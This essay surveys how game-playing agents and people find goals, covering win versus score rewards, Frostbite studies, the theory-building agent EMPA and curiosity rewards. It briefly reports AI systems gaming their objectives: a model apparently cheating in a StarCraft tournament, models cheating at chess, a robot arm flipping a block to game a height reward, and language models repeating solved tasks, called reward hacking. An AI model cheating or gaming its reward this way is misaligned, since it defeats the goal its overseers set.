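Go is the best evidence for rewarding an agent for winning rather than for its score. Players compete for territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins, whatever the margin. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned only from whether they won, and both became superhuman.

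Training a program to maximise its margin produces different play from training it to win. Suppose a player has a safe move that wins by 1 point for certain and a risky one that wins by 20 points four times out of five and otherwise loses by 5. The risky move has an average margin of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points. A program that maximises its average margin takes the risk and loses a fifth of such games, while one that maximises its chance of winning plays safe. A player who is behind should gamble in positions where a points-maximiser would settle for a narrow defeat. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that researchers had already found the score difference to be a less robust reward than the result.

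Programs trained only to win also have a weakness, because they give points away once they are ahead. *SAI* (2019) reports a test in which Leela Zero, a very strong Go program, and SAI, a program that can aim for high scores, each played a much weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs then examined 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. However, Leela Zero had won more games overall.

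If the goal is to win, these moves usually do no harm, but *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that they can occasionally add up until the program loses its advantage and the game. It proposes ranking outcomes, for example with any win above any loss and larger wins above smaller ones, and training the agent to reach outcomes as high in the ranking as possible. Nobody then has to decide how many points a win is worth. If the goal is instead to teach good play, or to play well with a handicap, winning is also only a stand-in for that goal.

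The reply also addresses the ranking problem in CoastRunners and Q*bert. An agent rewarded only for crossing the finish line would get nothing for circling the lagoon, and one rewarded for each completed level of Q*bert would get nothing from the bug or from jumping off the pyramid. Both rewards would be sparse, though.

In longer games, an agent may never receive a reward for winning. In StarCraft II, that reward was available from the start, but the first agents could not learn from it. The NetHack organisers ranked entries first by wins, and every entry tied at zero. In Pokémon Red, an agent that often fails to finish the first fifth of the story would never receive a reward for beating the Champion.

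In a game like Go, a program that trains against itself avoids this problem, because every game that isn't a draw has a winner. In NetHack, programs have recently become good enough to win. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, using software it had written to play the game. As far as he could determine, no language model had won the game before. For a program at that level, a reward for winning would not always be zero.

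An agent can also win in ways nobody wanted. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a report that the model apparently cheated in a StarCraft bot tournament, and other language models have cheated at chess.

The rules of Go define what counts as winning, but outside games someone has to write that definition first. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The people training it based its reward on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block upside down. A fuller definition would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

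## The view that people work out the goal and rules from what they see

Most new players of a video game soon have a fair idea of what they are supposed to do, even though they rarely have a written definition of success. Cognitive scientists including Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum, Samuel Gershman and Pedro Tsividis think this is because people build a theory of what the game's objects are, how they affect each other, and what counts as winning or losing. People then use this theory to plan their moves. On this view, points are one clue among many, and a player with enough other clues can manage without them.

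Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued for this view in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, using the 1983 Atari game Frostbite as an example. The player has to build an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes on a river. Landing on a white floe adds to the igloo and turns the floe blue. When the igloo is complete, the player has to get inside before the temperature drops to zero.

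After 924 hours of play, DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, had less than 10% of the score at this game of a professional tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but the first of these was still below 3.5% after two hours, and random play gets about 1.5%. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 15 to 20 minutes of playing. The tester had averaged 4,335. This was an informal test on two people, and it compares their best games with the tester's average, but the difference in learning speed is too large for that to explain.

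Frostbite awards points for each white floe, so following the score leads an agent through the steps of building an igloo. Without those points, DQN would have to finish a whole igloo by accident before it earned anything. Lake and colleagues thought people probably don't depend on the points in this way, because they can work out without such feedback that they should build the igloo.

### What a newcomer to Frostbite can see

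The score is at most a small part of what a new player has to go on. The other clues include:

- Layout: the shore is at the top of the screen, and rows of floes cross the water below it. There is nothing else to stand on, so the game is probably about jumping from floe to floe.
- Familiar objects: people know that an igloo is a shelter, that ice can carry a person and that freezing water is dangerous. A bird is harder to guess, since it could be food or a threat.
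- Animation and sound: as Farama Foundation's *Frostbite* describes, a block joins the igloo each time Bailey turns ice from white to blue. A player who sees both changes together can infer that one causes the other. In many games, a sound marks an important event in the same way.
- Blocked paths and actions that do nothing: the water closes off every route except the floes. Jumping on a blue floe adds no block, so the player learns to look for white ones. In other games, a door that stays shut suggests that she needs a key.
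- Death and restart: Bailey dies if he falls into the water, and the player carries on with one life fewer. Most people need to see this only once or twice.
- A countdown: according to the instructions on Every Game Going, the temperature starts at 45 degrees and falls steadily in the corner of the screen. A number that only goes down looks like a deadline.
- A new level: MobyGames notes that Bailey has to enter the finished igloo to reach the next level. When the game moves on at that moment, the player has good evidence that this was the aim.
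- Manuals and tips: players can read about rules that would take many deaths to discover. One of the tips on Arcade History's *Frostbite [Model AX-031]* is that hazards can't hurt Bailey while he is in mid-air.
- Other players: a beginner who sees an expert steer around the birds can infer that birds are dangerous, without ever touching one.

For some rules, the score adds little to these clues, since a player who lands on a white floe sees both the score and the igloo grow. She learns more from the score about fish, which earn points but add nothing to the igloo.

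### Changing the aim

Lake and colleagues also pointed out that someone who understands Frostbite can immediately switch to a new goal. Their examples include getting the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to a given score without going over, barely beating a friend, dying as quickly as possible, and touching every floe on the screen exactly once. Some people do play this way, for example by taking the 500-point route through Super Mario Bros.

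DQN can't switch goals, because it learns only how much return to expect after each action if it keeps playing for points. Suppose a white floe is worth 10 points, and the new goal is to finish as close as possible to 1,000 without going over. A player with 990 points who knows what white floes do can jump on one more and then avoid them. DQN may have learned that jumping now leads to another 600 points on average, but that figure combines the points from the jump with the points from everything it would do afterwards. To pursue the new goal, it would need a new reward and a lot more training.

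This is a good argument that points are not built into a player's goal, but a player who wants the lowest score may still have learned which actions to avoid by watching the score counter.

One reviewer of the paper objected to comparing people with DQN, arguing that the two are solving different tasks because people come to Frostbite after years of related problems while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of putting their own point. If prior knowledge is what makes people fast, the next question is which knowledge they use.

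### Blurring the birds in Frostbite

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played. They told participants which keys to use and asked them to work out the rest. Everyone received $2 for at least 15 minutes of play, plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on their score, so they had a reason to care about points.

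People did better than random play within the first minute. In three of the four games, some of them reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes, although this compares each person's best score so far with the tester's average. An improved version of DQN eventually did better than people in two of the games, Amidar and Stargunner, but only after far more practice.

The researchers then changed what people knew before they started Frostbite. One group played a version with blurred objects. Another read the original manual and answered questions about it. A third watched a recording, 1 minute and 26 seconds long, of a fairly good player. The results are for each person's first episode, or one full game.

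| Condition | Players | Mean first-episode score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |
| Watched a player | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Reading the manual raised the average score about fivefold, and watching another player raised it about threefold. Neither the readers nor the watchers had earned any points before the episode began, so their advantage can't have come from learning by reward.

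Tsividis and colleagues noted that people who watched the recording might simply have copied what they saw. People who read the manual had no moves to copy, which suggests that they turned the description into some sort of model of the game. But the manual covers both the goal and the roles of the objects, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Every group also played with a score, so we can't tell how much people learned from the points once they were playing.

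### A game with no score and no stated goal

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did remove the score. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told participants only to finish the game as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, not what finishing involved. Participants got no sign of success until the game ended, and earned $1 for completing it.

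The researchers made several versions with the same layout, rules and shortest solution, but different graphics. A separate group of 120 people played each one.

| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
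| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these visual cues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

People could find the goal without points, and in the original game they found it very quickly. Nearly everyone who played that version went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain coloured squares replaced the objects. Seeing a key and a door suggests getting the key first, and players lost that hint when they saw only squares.

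Knowing what the objects were mattered less than seeing that they were objects. With plain blocks on an otherwise empty platform, people could still go from one block to the next and see what happened. Once decoys covered the platforms, they didn't know where to look, and the average time rose from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. With all the cues removed, they wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25, and many of those who stayed said they could solve the game only by memorising it. This version was probably harder than its average of 20 minutes suggests.

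Loss of prior knowledge explains most of the human results better than clutter on the screen does. To check whether the altered versions were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. They gave it a curiosity reward because ordinary programs could not solve the game. Making objects unrecognisable or hiding them among decoys did not much change how long the program took. It slowed down only when platforms and ladders that worked alike no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns the same way.

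Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The 30 participants assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that acted at random collected almost four times as much reward. But if the task-setter wanted players to reach the princess, the participants did the right thing, and the program's higher total is irrelevant.

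### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hiding the objects' identities more than doubled the time people took in one study and had no detectable effect in the other. Neither paper explains the difference, but the studies' designs suggest several reasons.

The most important difference is probably which objects the researchers hid. In Frostbite they blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams but left the water, ice floes and igloo clear, so players could still see what to stand on, what to avoid falling into and what they were building. In the platform game, plain blocks replaced the key and the door, which were the best evidence about the goal.

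Real-world knowledge is also less useful for the objects that the Frostbite study blurred. As Tsividis and colleagues pointed out, a bird could be good or bad for the player, and the birds in Frostbite push Bailey around, which no real bird of that size could do. Crabs and clams appear only in later levels, so many beginners probably never saw them in their first episode.

The measurements also differ. Frostbite players could score from their first successful jump, whereas people in the platform game had to complete the whole task, so one wrong idea about the goal could delay them by minutes. The Frostbite estimates are also imprecise. The intervals around the averages of 356 and 417 are so wide that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

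Tsividis and colleagues argued that people rely mainly on general assumptions, for example that the world consists of lasting objects whose properties they can discover. The platform game study supports this broader point, since people lost more time when they couldn't pick out the objects than when they could pick them out but not recognise them. Repeating the Frostbite experiment with the floes and the igloo blurred could settle the remaining disagreement between the studies.

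### A program that builds a theory

If people learn games by building theories, a program that does the same should learn at about the same speed. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such a program, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent (EMPA), which repeats the three steps in its name.

First, it infers the rules. EMPA represents a game as a short program with three parts: how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game in a win or a loss. With only ten types of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games of this kind. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

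p(rules | observations) ∝ p(observations | rules) × p(rules)

The left side is the probability of a set of rules given what EMPA has observed, and ∝ means "is proportional to". EMPA starts by treating all sets of rules as equally likely, so its ranking depends only on how well each set predicts what happened. When objects touch, a set of rules gets a factor of 1 − ε if it correctly accounts for the result and ε if it doesn't, where ε is a small number.

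Suppose ε is 0.01, and EMPA is considering whether red blocks are deadly or harmless. It touches one and dies. The "deadly" rule gets 0.99 and the "harmless" rule gets 0.01, so the odds are now 99 to 1 that red blocks are deadly. Because EMPA assumes that all red blocks behave alike, it can learn to avoid all of them from a single death.

Second, EMPA explores to fill gaps in its theory. It sets a goal of bringing together each pair of object types that it has not yet seen touch. If it learns that it can remove objects of a certain type, it also tries removing all of them, in case that wins the game.

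Third, it plans. EMPA uses its best current theory to simulate what would follow from different actions, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. It rates each imagined situation as

value = goal reward + subgoal reward + progress reward

For example, if EMPA's theory is that collecting all the diamonds wins the game, then collecting the last diamond achieves the goal, collecting any other is a subgoal, and moving closer to a diamond is progress. EMPA calculates all three from this theory, and none of them is the game's score. If the game then departs from the plan in a way that matters, EMPA plans again.

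In a simplified version of Zelda, the player has to take a key to a door while avoiding creatures. EMPA begins by watching how the creatures move. It then touches one object of each type and learns that walls stop it and creatures kill it. Once it has picked up the key, it tests everything again, because the key might have changed what it can do. This time, touching the door wins the level. On the next level, where the objects are in different places, EMPA can immediately plan a route to the key and then the door.

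### How EMPA compares with people

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 simple games. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, and the colours changed from person to person, so players could not recognise objects by their appearance. As in the platform game, they had to find out what to do by trying things, a demand that the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark later made of AI systems. The researchers measured efficiency as

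efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gets 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. One who completes two in the same number of steps gets 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. That is a generous standard for matching people, but the improved DQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people in 67 games. In the puzzle game Bait, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. The DQN agent needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two levels and had not solved the third after a million. When the researchers replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with random exploration, it failed to win many of the games.

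Like people, EMPA headed directly for particular objects and touched deadly things only a few times, whereas the DQN agent typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

But EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to interpret an image. It was also told which object it controlled and which ones were walls. Most importantly, it expressed its theories in a simplified form of the language used to write the games, so it was searching among roughly the right kinds of rules from the start. Tsividis and colleagues said it was an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

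EMPA's results therefore show that a learner with suitable concepts can master such games as quickly as people do by building theories and testing them. They are weaker evidence that people learn this way, since another method might produce similar results. EMPA could infer the goal without following a score, by working out why it had won or lost, but it still needed to observe when it had done so.

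### Fast learning from the score

Much of the case against the score relies on DQN's slow learning. EfficientZero, an agent that Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, undermines that part. It learned 26 Atari games with the score as its reward and about two hours of play per game, roughly as much practice as the professional tester had. Its median human-normalised score was 1.09, where 1 is the tester's level, and it beat the tester in 14 games.

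The average was higher still, at 1.94, but a few games account for much of it. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 points to the tester's 30.5. Its normalised score for that game, 14.3, is more than a quarter of the total across all 26 games.

So using the score as the objective does not make slow learning inevitable. DQN was slow partly because of its method, and better methods have removed much of the delay. But EfficientZero did not learn how the games work from points alone. It is based on MuZero, which plans with a learned model but trains that model only to predict rewards, future returns and good moves. Ye and colleagues thought this gave the model too little to learn from, since a reward is a single number and often zero. They also trained EfficientZero to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which has hundreds of numbers and provides something to learn from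 at every step. Without this extra training, its average fell from 1.94 to 0.88 and its median from 1.09 to 0.34.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached a similar level with BBF, an agent that does not plan ahead. It too learned from the score in two hours of play and did substantially worse without a similar prediction task. BBF updated its network eight times for each step it played, so it got far more training out of those two hours than DQN would have. As of 2023, no agent had reached human level in all 26 games with so little play.

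These agents therefore took their aim from the score but learned much of what they knew about the game from the screen. This makes them closer than DQN to Lake and colleagues' picture of a human player, although their aim is still fixed. An agent like EfficientZero could perhaps reuse its model of a game for a new aim, but it would have to relearn which situations are valuable and which moves are good.

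EfficientZero still did poorly on Frostbite. After two hours it averaged 296 points, less than the 356 that Tsividis and colleagues' beginners averaged in their first episode, though the test conditions differed. But an earlier agent, SPR, also learned from the score in two hours and averaged about 1,820, so the choice of objective can't be the only reason for EfficientZero's poor result.

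## The view that people are moved by curiosity, progress and control

EfficientZero's objective came from a game's points, and EMPA's from wins and losses. Many researchers in psychology and AI think that people are also motivated by rewards they generate themselves. Even in a game that keeps no score, a player may explore a cave because she has never seen it, practise a jump because she is getting better at it, or build a tool because it lets her do more.

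Researchers call such a reward intrinsic, meaning that the learner computes it instead of getting it from the task. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions for machines. One rewarded a program when its predictions about its surroundings were wrong, and the other when its predictions improved. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and other roboticists developed the second version in the 2000s. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces recent agents that choose what to practise back to this work.

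Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued more generally that animals generate their own reward, whereas reinforcement learning usually treats reward as coming from the environment. An animal's surroundings contain only things like food and predators, and something inside the animal has to turn these into reward. Evolution shaped that process, and it could favour animals that enjoy exploring, even when a particular outing brings no food, because exploring benefits them over a lifetime. By the same argument, the points on a screen are just something a player sees, and they are rewarding only if her brain makes them so.

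Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who criticised Silver and Sutton's proposal, also thinks the brain has a built-in reward function, located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his view, it makes pain bad and eating good when one is hungry, and it leads people, at least sometimes, to compassion and to following norms. Such a function covers far more than a game's score does, and curiosity would be only one part of it. Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute the idea, partly because they disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. He also doesn't think the reward function explains why people can do things that AI can't.

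### Four candidate rewards

"Curiosity" can mean several things, which lead to different behaviour. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) gives formulas for novelty, information gain and empowerment, and studies how closely each one matches human-like play. Learning progress is the fourth candidate meaning.

Novelty is high when a player sees something she has rarely seen before. If p(s) is the share of her time that she has spent in situation s, the novelty of a visit to s is −log₂ p(s). The average over all her visits is the input entropy:

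H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If a player divides her time equally among four rooms, the entropy of that distribution is 2 bits. If she spends 97% of her time in one room and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits. A visit to one of the neglected rooms then has a novelty of 6.6 bits, compared with 0.04 bits for the familiar room, so a novelty reward would encourage her to visit the neglected rooms.

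Information gain measures how much she learns about how the game works:

information gain = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

Suppose a player has four keys, one of which opens a door, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Her uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the first key fails, three remain and her uncertainty falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so she gains about 0.42 bits of information. If the first key works, she gains the full 2 bits. Trying a failed key again gives her no new information.

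Learning progress is the change in how well she does something:

learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate

If a player lands a jump on 2 of her first 10 attempts and 6 of the next 10, her learning progress is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is zero for a jump she always lands and for one that is impossible. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* uses a related definition, the rate at which a person's predictions improve.

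Researchers disagree about whether a drop in performance should attract a player to a task or put her off. If her success rate at a jump falls from 0.6 to 0.2, her learning progress is −0.4, and she would avoid the jump. If only the size of the change mattered, she would be attracted to the jump instead. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for ignoring the sign.

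Empowerment measures control, or how much a player's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is her action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose among her actions. If every action has a fixed result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results. In an open room where four moves lead to four different squares, empowerment is 2 bits. In a dead end where one move works and the other three leave her where she is, there are two possible results, so it is 1 bit. If a storm blows her to a random square whatever she does, empowerment is zero.

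### Agents trained on curiosity alone

Agent57 used novelty to find points, but the score still decided which behaviour was best. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the score from training altogether. They tested 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. A neural network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the size of the error:

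reward = ‖predicted view − actual view‖²

The network predicts a list of numbers that summarises the screen, because errors in predicting raw pixels often come from trivial details. The agent's reward is the sum of the squared errors. If the network predicts (1, 2) and the actual summary is (1, 5), the reward is 0² + 3² = 9. As the network gets better at predicting familiar events, the agent earns less from them and has to look elsewhere for reward.

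Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the goal. In Breakout, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive will reach a high score without any reward for points. The curious agents mostly avoided dying anyway, since death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

The curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with one way of summarising the screen, and in 70% with another. In some games, they scored about as well as agents trained on the score. As a Breakout player knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earned points as a by-product of its curiosity. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with a larger training set-up discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents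 controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

Random play is a low bar, though, and in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey the curious agents did not clear it.

Burda and colleagues thought game designers' habits might explain the successes. Designers want to keep people interested, so they tend to put new scenery, enemies and puzzles beyond each challenge. They also tend to award points for getting past the challenge. An agent that looks for new things will then collect many of the points on the way. *Level Design Patterns That Invoke Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, an experiment with 254 players, notes that designers of open-world games use such patterns to arouse curiosity and guide players. Before the experiment, the evidence that these patterns work was only theoretical.

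If this explanation is right, curious agents do well in games because people built the games for curious players, and they may do much worse in tasks that nobody designed that way. Curiosity also doesn't give an agent the intended goal. A curious agent in CoastRunners would probably leave the lagoon once it could predict the targets, but it would have no particular reason to finish the race.

Curiosity can still help an agent that has a goal. Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze with a single reward of 1 at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. When the researchers added curiosity, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

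### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so it kept getting a reward for switching. This drastically slowed its progress towards the goal, although with enough training some agents learned to reach it consistently.

A better predictor would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent repeatedly flips a fair coin, and its predictor correctly gives each side a probability of ½. If the reward is the surprise of each result, −log₂ ½, the agent earns 1 bit per flip forever. A device with 1,000 equally likely results would earn it about 10 bits each time. A reward for novelty has the same weakness if every burst of static counts as a new situation.

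One proposed fix is to leave out of the summary anything the agent can't affect. Researchers train a network to guess an action from the views before and after it. The network learns to keep details that help it guess and can ignore others, such as leaves blowing in the wind. This method produced the 75% figure for Atari, but it only partly solved the television problem, because the agent's own action changed the channel.

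Another fix is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error. Once the agent knows a coin is fair, its predictions stop improving and further flips teach it nothing about the coin, so its learning progress and information gain both fall to zero. Empowerment, which rewards control, gives the television only a little value because the agent can choose whether to change the picture but not what comes on, and having more channels doesn't give it more control.

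When learning progress depends on success, it is zero for an impossible task, but it is also zero for a difficult one until the learner first succeeds, so it can't be used to tell the two apart before then.

### Choosing what to practise

People can waste time on unlearnable tasks too. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied whether people avoid such tasks. Their 382 participants chose among four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In the easiest family, only one feature varied, and it determined the answer. The second family had an extra feature that didn't affect the answer, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the answers were random.

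Everyone made 15 compulsory guesses about each family and then 250 guesses about whichever families they chose. They received $1 regardless of how well they did. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other group no goal except to finish.

| | No set goal | Told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 186 | 196 |
| Share of choices, easiest family | 33.0% | 20.6% |
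| Share of choices, random family | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| Mastered all three learnable families | 52 | 88 |

Twenty-eight percent of the people with no set goal mastered everything there was to learn, though they had nothing to gain from it. Telling people to learn raised this to 45%, but it also led them to spend more time on the random family.

To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to two quantities:

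value of a family = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

The success rate is calculated from a person's last 15 guesses about a family, and learning progress is the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. Suppose someone gives success rate a weight of −1 and progress a weight of 2, so she likes both difficulty and progress. The random family, with a success rate of 0.5 and no progress, has a value of −0.5. A learnable family with a success rate of 0.6 and progress of 0.3 has a value of −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, so she prefers it. If she cared only about difficulty, she would choose the random one.

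The two quantities together explained choices better than either alone for more than 70% of people in each group. People told to learn tended to favour families where they made more mistakes, and people with no set goal tended to favour easier ones. Learning progress had about the same weight in both groups.

Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly followed difficulty. That fits the theory that attention to progress protects a learner from a noisy television. But the researchers grouped people by their choices during the task, so the difference doesn't prove that attention to progress made them learn better. Participants had no points to collect, but they were told after every guess whether they were right, which allowed them to notice their progress.

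Novelty seems to matter as well. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed with an activity longer when they were making more progress. When they switched, they favoured activities that looked new and in which they expected to progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about finding hidden characters also preferred activities that offered novelty and progress.

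### Progress before the first success

A person who tries one combination after another on a lock fails every time until the last. Her success rate stays at zero, yet she knows that she is getting closer. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), call this latent learning progress. They measured how much of the search was left:

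search left = 1 − (combinations tried / combinations possible)

The search left drops to zero once the person finds the answer. If there are 12 possible combinations and she has tried 9 without success, the search left is 3/12, or 0.25.

The researchers asked 175 students to play an alchemy game with six potions. In each of 144 rounds, a student chose a potion, picked ingredients in order and learned whether the recipe was right. Recipes used two or four of the four available ingredients, which gave 12 or 24 possible orders. The students got no reward for making a potion.

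A model based on success rate and latent progress best fit about 63% of the students. A version that also allowed for links between recipes best fit another 22%, and a model based on success rate and ordinary learning progress best fit only 12%. On average, students chose potions that they often failed to make but were close to working out. The design favoured latent progress, because each recipe was fixed and a student could rule out every order that failed. Latent progress would be harder to calculate in a game of skill, where the same jump can fail nine times and then succeed.

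Eight students mostly repeated a few potions they had already solved. They succeeded in 67% of the rounds in which they chose the potion, but in 46% of a final test that covered all six. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found a similar pattern in two language models, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. Both succeeded more often than people when choosing their own potions, but did worse on the test. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the drop somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were closer to people's, and it learned nearly every recipe.

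The researchers described the repetition as reward hacking, although they had not asked the models to succeed as often as possible. So even when a task has no score, a learner that favours success over learning can keep repeating actions that already succeed.

### Control in Little Alchemy

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover up to 720 of them. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed the choices of 29,493 players, who received no outside reward. On average, they tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

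Brändle and colleagues used a simpler definition of empowerment, the number of new elements that an element can lead to. Clay and life make a human, which leads to 83 others. Space and life make an alien, which leads to one. Players don't know the recipes in advance, so the researchers estimated the value of a combination as

expected empowerment = chance that it works × average empowerment of what it might make

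If a player thinks clay and life have a 50% chance of making a human and otherwise make nothing, the combination is worth 0.5 × 83 = 41.5 to her. A combination certain to make an alien is worth 1. The researchers used neural networks trained on word meanings and part of the game's recipes to estimate what players would expect.

Empowerment predicted players' choices better than a preference for rarely used elements did, with weights of 0.38 and 0.22. It still predicted choices when the researchers compared only combinations that would both work or both fail, so players were not just looking for any combination that worked. Players were also more likely to continue playing after finding elements with many uses, and less likely to continue after a recent run of successes.

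The researchers then made two smaller versions of the game with the same recipes, one with recognisable names and pictures for the elements and one with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Flut". The 97 people who played the meaningful version found 89 elements on average, while the 98 who played the scrambled version found 28. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the meaningful version, but the researchers found no sign of it in the scrambled one. People evidently need prior knowledge to tell which things will be useful, much as players in the platform game needed to recognise the key and the door.

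It is less clear that players value control for its own sake. Someone who only wants to find as many elements as possible should also prefer a human to an alien, because the human leads to more discoveries, and she might play longer after finding it because she has more to try. In the two smaller versions, people earned money for each new element, so seeking empowerment was a sensible way to earn more.

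Language models are a useful comparison because researchers can tell them directly to find new elements. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested four models, giving each 500 attempts in Little Alchemy 2. Two versions of Llama 3.1 found 9 and 25 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. People found 42 within their first 500 attempts, but 90% of them stopped before reaching 500, so the comparison is unfair to people.

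The first three models mostly chose elements they had used less often and gave almost no weight to empowerment. In the larger Llama model, the activity that best predicted its choice appeared in the first layer of the network, while information about empowerment was clearest in layer 72. Pan and colleagues suggested that the model chose too early to use this information. The reasoning model o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did. The game's stated aim was to find new elements, so a learner can favour empowering choices as a means to an ordinary goal.

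Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, gives players more freedom. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), 24 adults and 26 children played it for up to 20 minutes with no score or stated goal. People who unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a tool, also had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. The paper notes that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

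Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This might mean that people seek novelty at first and control later. But skilled players reach more situations and learn to do more things whatever their motive, so the correlations don't show what they were seeking.

Adults did better on every measure of exploration than agents trained on two kinds of intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for staying healthy and unlocking achievements also beat those agents on most measures. More than half of the adults had played Minecraft before, which gave people an advantage. If curiosity moves people, either these two rewards captured only part of it or the agents lacked the knowledge to use it well.

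### Why people keep playing

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but people play some games for years. In 2006 the psychologists Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski used self-determination theory to study why people keep playing. According to this theory, people have basic needs for autonomy (feeling that their choices are their own), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Players who reported that a game met these needs tended to enjoy it more and to want to keep playing.

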